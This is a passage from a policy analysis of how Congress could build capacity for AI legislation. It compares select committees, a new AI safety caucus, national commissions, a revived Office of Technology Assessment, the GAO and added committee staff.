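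The task force ended with that Congress. Members of both parties encouraged Johnson to appoint another, and Obernolte suggested a select committee, but by mid-2025 the House had created neither. This left no group whose job was to promote all the bills together.

### The AI safety caucus of November 2026

Members can form a caucus without asking their leaders. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, started the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on 19 November 2026 with Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 other founding members. The caucus plans to endorse bills, connect congressional offices with experts, and give members outside the main committees a way to contribute.

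Its most distinctive plan is to bring in developers, officials and technical experts for a briefing soon after a serious AI incident. The briefing could happen within days, faster than a committee could negotiate for documents. But companies would attend voluntarily and choose what to disclose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they answered House Democrats' letters.

The older Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus exists mainly to inform policymakers. The new group is meant to promote legislation, so disagreements among its members matter more. Five of them split in June over the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte and Trahan released it, and Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who lead a Democratic panel on AI, rejected it the same day. They said in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion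 Draft on AI* (2026) that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The sponsors' later revisions may have reduced the disagreement.

The caucus also has 21 Democrats and only eight Republicans, counting the co-chairs. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, thought the number of Republicans was notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Still, only two of the 12 Republicans on the 2024 task force, Obernolte and Ben Cline of Virginia, were founding members of the caucus. Because a caucus relies on volunteers, party leaders can't guarantee equal numbers as they can on a task force.

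### The National Security Commission on AI, 2018–2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defence bill of August 2018. Members of Congress chose 12 of its 15 commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the others. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission. Commissioners from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle brought technical knowledge, but their companies also sold computing services to the government. After a privacy group sued, a federal court ruled in 2020 that the commission had to open its meetings to the public.

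The commission published its final report in March 2021, 31 months after Congress created it. It did not wait until then to influence legislation. During 2020 it sent Congress several sets of recommendations, some with draft text that the Armed Services committees could put into the next defence bill. That bill, which became law in January 2021, adopted or adapted several of them:

- The head of the Pentagon's AI centre began reporting to the deputy defence secretary.
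- The Pentagon gained authority to set up a senior steering committee on emerging technology.
- The government set up a task force to plan the shared research resource that the CREATE AI Act would make permanent.

The commission also proposed a 40 percent tax credit for building chip factories in the United States, and in 2022 Congress enacted one of 25 percent. Many companies and members of Congress had wanted something similar, so the commission was only partly responsible. For the same reason, a count of its enacted recommendations is an unreliable measure of its influence.

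The commission's more expensive and ambitious ideas did worse. Congress did not create the academy the commission proposed for training civilian technologists. It also wanted annual federal spending on non-defence AI research to reach $32 billion. In their 2024 roadmap, Schumer and the other members of the Senate AI Working Group were still asking Congress to reach that figure "as soon as possible".

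This is a better legislative record than the House task force has, but the commission had an easier job. It mostly asked the Pentagon to reorganise itself and spend money on AI, and its proposals could be added to a bill that Congress passes every year. A commission that wanted to restrict what AI companies may build would face more opposition and might have no such bill to use.

### Zoë Baird's case for a new commission

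*A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), published in October, argues for a bipartisan commission with members from inside and outside government. Zoë Baird, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, starts from the unusual fact that the AI industry's own leaders are warning of catastrophe and asking for regulation. She thinks this should end the debate about whether government needs to act, but that Congress is not ready to answer what government should do.

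The commission would include the leaders of the congressional committees on technology, commerce and national security, along with former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts. Baird would give it six months to produce a first report on four subjects:

1. What the federal government should do about AI, and which abilities it urgently needs to build.
2. What developers and the companies that use their models should be responsible for, and how to enforce it.
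3. How developers, agencies and allied governments should share information about risks.
4. Which international agreements to seek first, including with China.

Baird would require government safety reviews and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, without waiting for the commission.

Baird's precedents show how useful a commission can be, but they do not support her timetable. Congress passed the law creating the Aspin–Brown commission, on which she served, in October 1994, and the commission reported in March 1996, about 17 months later. After the Cold War, some members of Congress had wanted to abolish the CIA. The commission instead proposed directing intelligence work towards newer threats, including international terrorism. Congress kept the agency but put off most of the proposals for stronger central control of intelligence until after the September 11 attacks.

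Congress created the 9/11 Commission in November 2002, and the commission reported 20 months later. It had five members from each party and could subpoena witnesses. The victims' families and an approaching election helped Congress pass a major intelligence law within five months of the report.

Baird's example of a body that produced a plan in six months was a private task force on sharing intelligence. The Markle Foundation, which she then led, brought it together in April 2002. She says agencies began to follow the task force's advice before the 9/11 Commission had finished. The task force needed no law and had no powers over anyone, whereas a congressional commission would need the president's signature, appointments, staff and, for some of its work, security clearances. If Trump signed the founding law at the end of March 2027 and the members were ready to start two months later, a report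 that took six months would be finished at the end of November. The standing committees could then begin writing a bill.

Baird's commission could only make recommendations, unlike the base-closing commissions, whose lists took effect unless Congress rejected them. Giving seats to committee leaders would help, because they could introduce its proposals. Giving seats to AI developers is riskier. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who is leaving the House, already complains that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. "I don't think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it," he wrote, according to Newsweek. The commission could reduce this risk by hearing developers as witnesses and reserving seats for people with no financial interest in the result.

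### The Office of Technology Assessment

Max Moran (2026) instead wants Congress to rebuild the technical staff it lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. His article, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, appeared in The American Prospect in September. Moran writes for the Revolving Door Project, which studies corporate influence on government. He reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, and members have few other places to go for technical advice.

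Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 because members no longer wanted to rely on the executive branch for explanations of its own programmes. The office's board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, and its chair alternated between the chambers. The board could subpoena witnesses and documents by majority vote, so neither party could issue a subpoena without at least one vote from the other. The board also appointed the director for a term of up to six years.

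Any committee chair, including the chair of a select committee, could ask the Office of Technology Assessment for a study. Analysts then consulted outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, nearly 5,000 of them each year according to the office's publication *The Assessment Process*. The staff wanted to hear disagreement, so they did not ask panels for a consensus. The finished report gave Congress options without recommending one.

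The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked carefully but often slowly, and a full report could take 18 months or more. At the rate METR measured for 2019 to 2025, the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow about sixfold in that time. The OTA also gave briefings and wrote shorter papers, which would be better suited to a field changing this quickly.

The office published about 750 reports and papers. Its budget reached $21.3 million in 1995, or $33.4 million in 2019 prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Congress limited it to 143 employees for most of its last decade, though it also used many contractors.

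The OTA's history is less simple than Moran's account, in which conservatives closed a resounding success because it annoyed them. In 1979 Jim Sasser, a Tennessee Democrat who oversaw its budget, passed on complaints that most of its studies ended up "in the warehouse gathering dust". Republicans became more hostile in the 1980s, when OTA analysts doubted President Reagan's planned ballistic missile shield. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some OTA staff of trying to discredit the plan. Rush Holt, a physicist and former Democratic representative, later said the analysts had simply seen that the shield would not work as claimed.

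When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, they wanted to cut government spending and began with Congress itself. Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the bill funding Congress, praised the "good, solid professionals" at the Office of Technology Assessment but said other agencies could do their work. Some Republicans disagreed. Henry Hyde of Illinois supported a plan to keep most of the office, cut its budget by about a third and move it into the Congressional Research Service, but Congress did not go through with it.

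Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board, which Van Hollen's plan would require. The House tried in 2019 with $6 million, but the final spending bill left the money out. If Congress funded the office from October 2027 and hiring analysts took six months, an 18-month study would appear in October 2029. That would be too late to help with the FRONTIER Act in 2027, though the office could help Congress correct the law later.

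The 1972 law does not let the OTA run laboratories or test facilities, so the office would also need outside help to study new models. If a committee wanted to know whether a model could hack a power grid, the office would have to hire a contractor or ask an agency such as CAISI to test the model.

### What the Government Accountability Office does instead

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does part of the OTA's work. It started with a trial study, published in November 2002, of fingerprint scans and similar technology for border security. By the end of 2019 it had produced 16 technology assessments. Congress supported this work through instructions attached to spending bills but did not write it into the GAO's legal duties.

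In 2019 the Government Accountability Office opened a larger science and technology office. The agency had 49 people working in the area and planned to expand to as many as 140, about the size of the Office of Technology Assessment's permanent staff. The new office has since published several reports on generative AI.

As an auditor, the GAO is well placed to check whether an agency is carrying out an AI law. It has broad rights to see federal records, but much less power to obtain records from private companies. An AI committee could ask the GAO to review CAISI's testing programme, but would probably need its own subpoenas to see a developer's unpublished results.

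### How the alternatives compare

The table compares each body with a select committee. The times for past bodies run from their creation to their main report, except that the forums' time starts at Schumer's announcement.

| Body | Speed | Expertise | Can it compel evidence? | Can it write law? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select committee | Weeks to set up in the House, usually longer in the Senate | Members, plus any engineers it hires | If its founding resolution allows it | It can draft bills, and report them if its resolution allows it |
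| Leaders' forum or task force | 10 to 11 months in 2023–24 | Mostly invited experts | No | It can only recommend |
| Caucus | Possibly days for a briefing | Mostly invited experts | No | Its members can introduce bills |
| Commission | 17 to 31 months for the three described above | Commissioners and specialist staff | If its founding law allows it | It can draft text for a committee |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Often 18 months or more for a full report | Permanent analysts and outside panels | Yes, by a vote of its board | No, it offers options |
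| Government Accountability Office | Often a year or more for a full report | Permanent analysts and auditors | Broadly from agencies, much less from companies | No, it can only recommend |
| Standing committees with more staff | They can start now, and hiring takes months | New specialists for each committee | Yes | Yes |

Only committees can both demand a company's records and report a bill, so the other bodies are more useful as additions to a committee than as replacements. A caucus could persuade members to support a select committee's bill. The GAO could check how the government carried out the resulting law, and a revived OTA could study longer-term questions at the committee's request.

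A commission would work well alongside a select committee that can report bills. It could work on problems that need more time, such as how to verify an agreement with China, while the committee wrote rules for testing and incident reports. Baird is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, which wants a joint select committee, so people who favour one idea need not oppose the other. But pairing a commission with a committee that can only study AI would be wasteful. The two would compete for the same experts, and congressional leaders could postpone a vote until both had reported.

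### More staff for the existing committees

A simpler option is to leave the committees as they are and hire staff who understand AI. The committees can already issue subpoenas and report bills, and their chairs would lose no jurisdiction. Congress also wouldn't need a resolution to create a new body, since committees can hire staff within the budgets their chambers approve.

There is good evidence that committees need the help. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises governments, reported that committee staff had fallen by 38 percent between 1981 and 2015. Hearings fell by 63 percent over roughly the same period. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the academy recommended strengthening the GAO and CRS itself and appointing a congressional science adviser to help committees recruit specialists.

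If nine House committees with a claim to AI each hired three specialists at $200,000 a year, including benefits, the cost would be $5.4 million a year, compared with $8 million for a select committee with a staff of 40. Finding 27 people with the right skills would be harder than funding them, and the select committee would need only about ten engineers. A shared team at the GAO or a revived OTA could serve all nine committees with fewer people.

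More staff would not settle which committee is in charge, however. The *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025), from the lobbying firm BGR Group, found almost every committee holding hearings and introducing bills on AI. Well-informed staff might help those committees find mistakes in each other's work, but they could also help each chair make a stronger case for keeping control of the subject. If Energy and Commerce and the Judiciary Committee disagreed about who should be liable for an AI accident, their engineers could explain how the accident happened, but the members would still have to decide whose bill to use.

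A few good engineers on each of the two House committees handling the FRONTIER Act might help the bill more than a new committee would, but a broader package would still need someone to combine many committees' work into one text.
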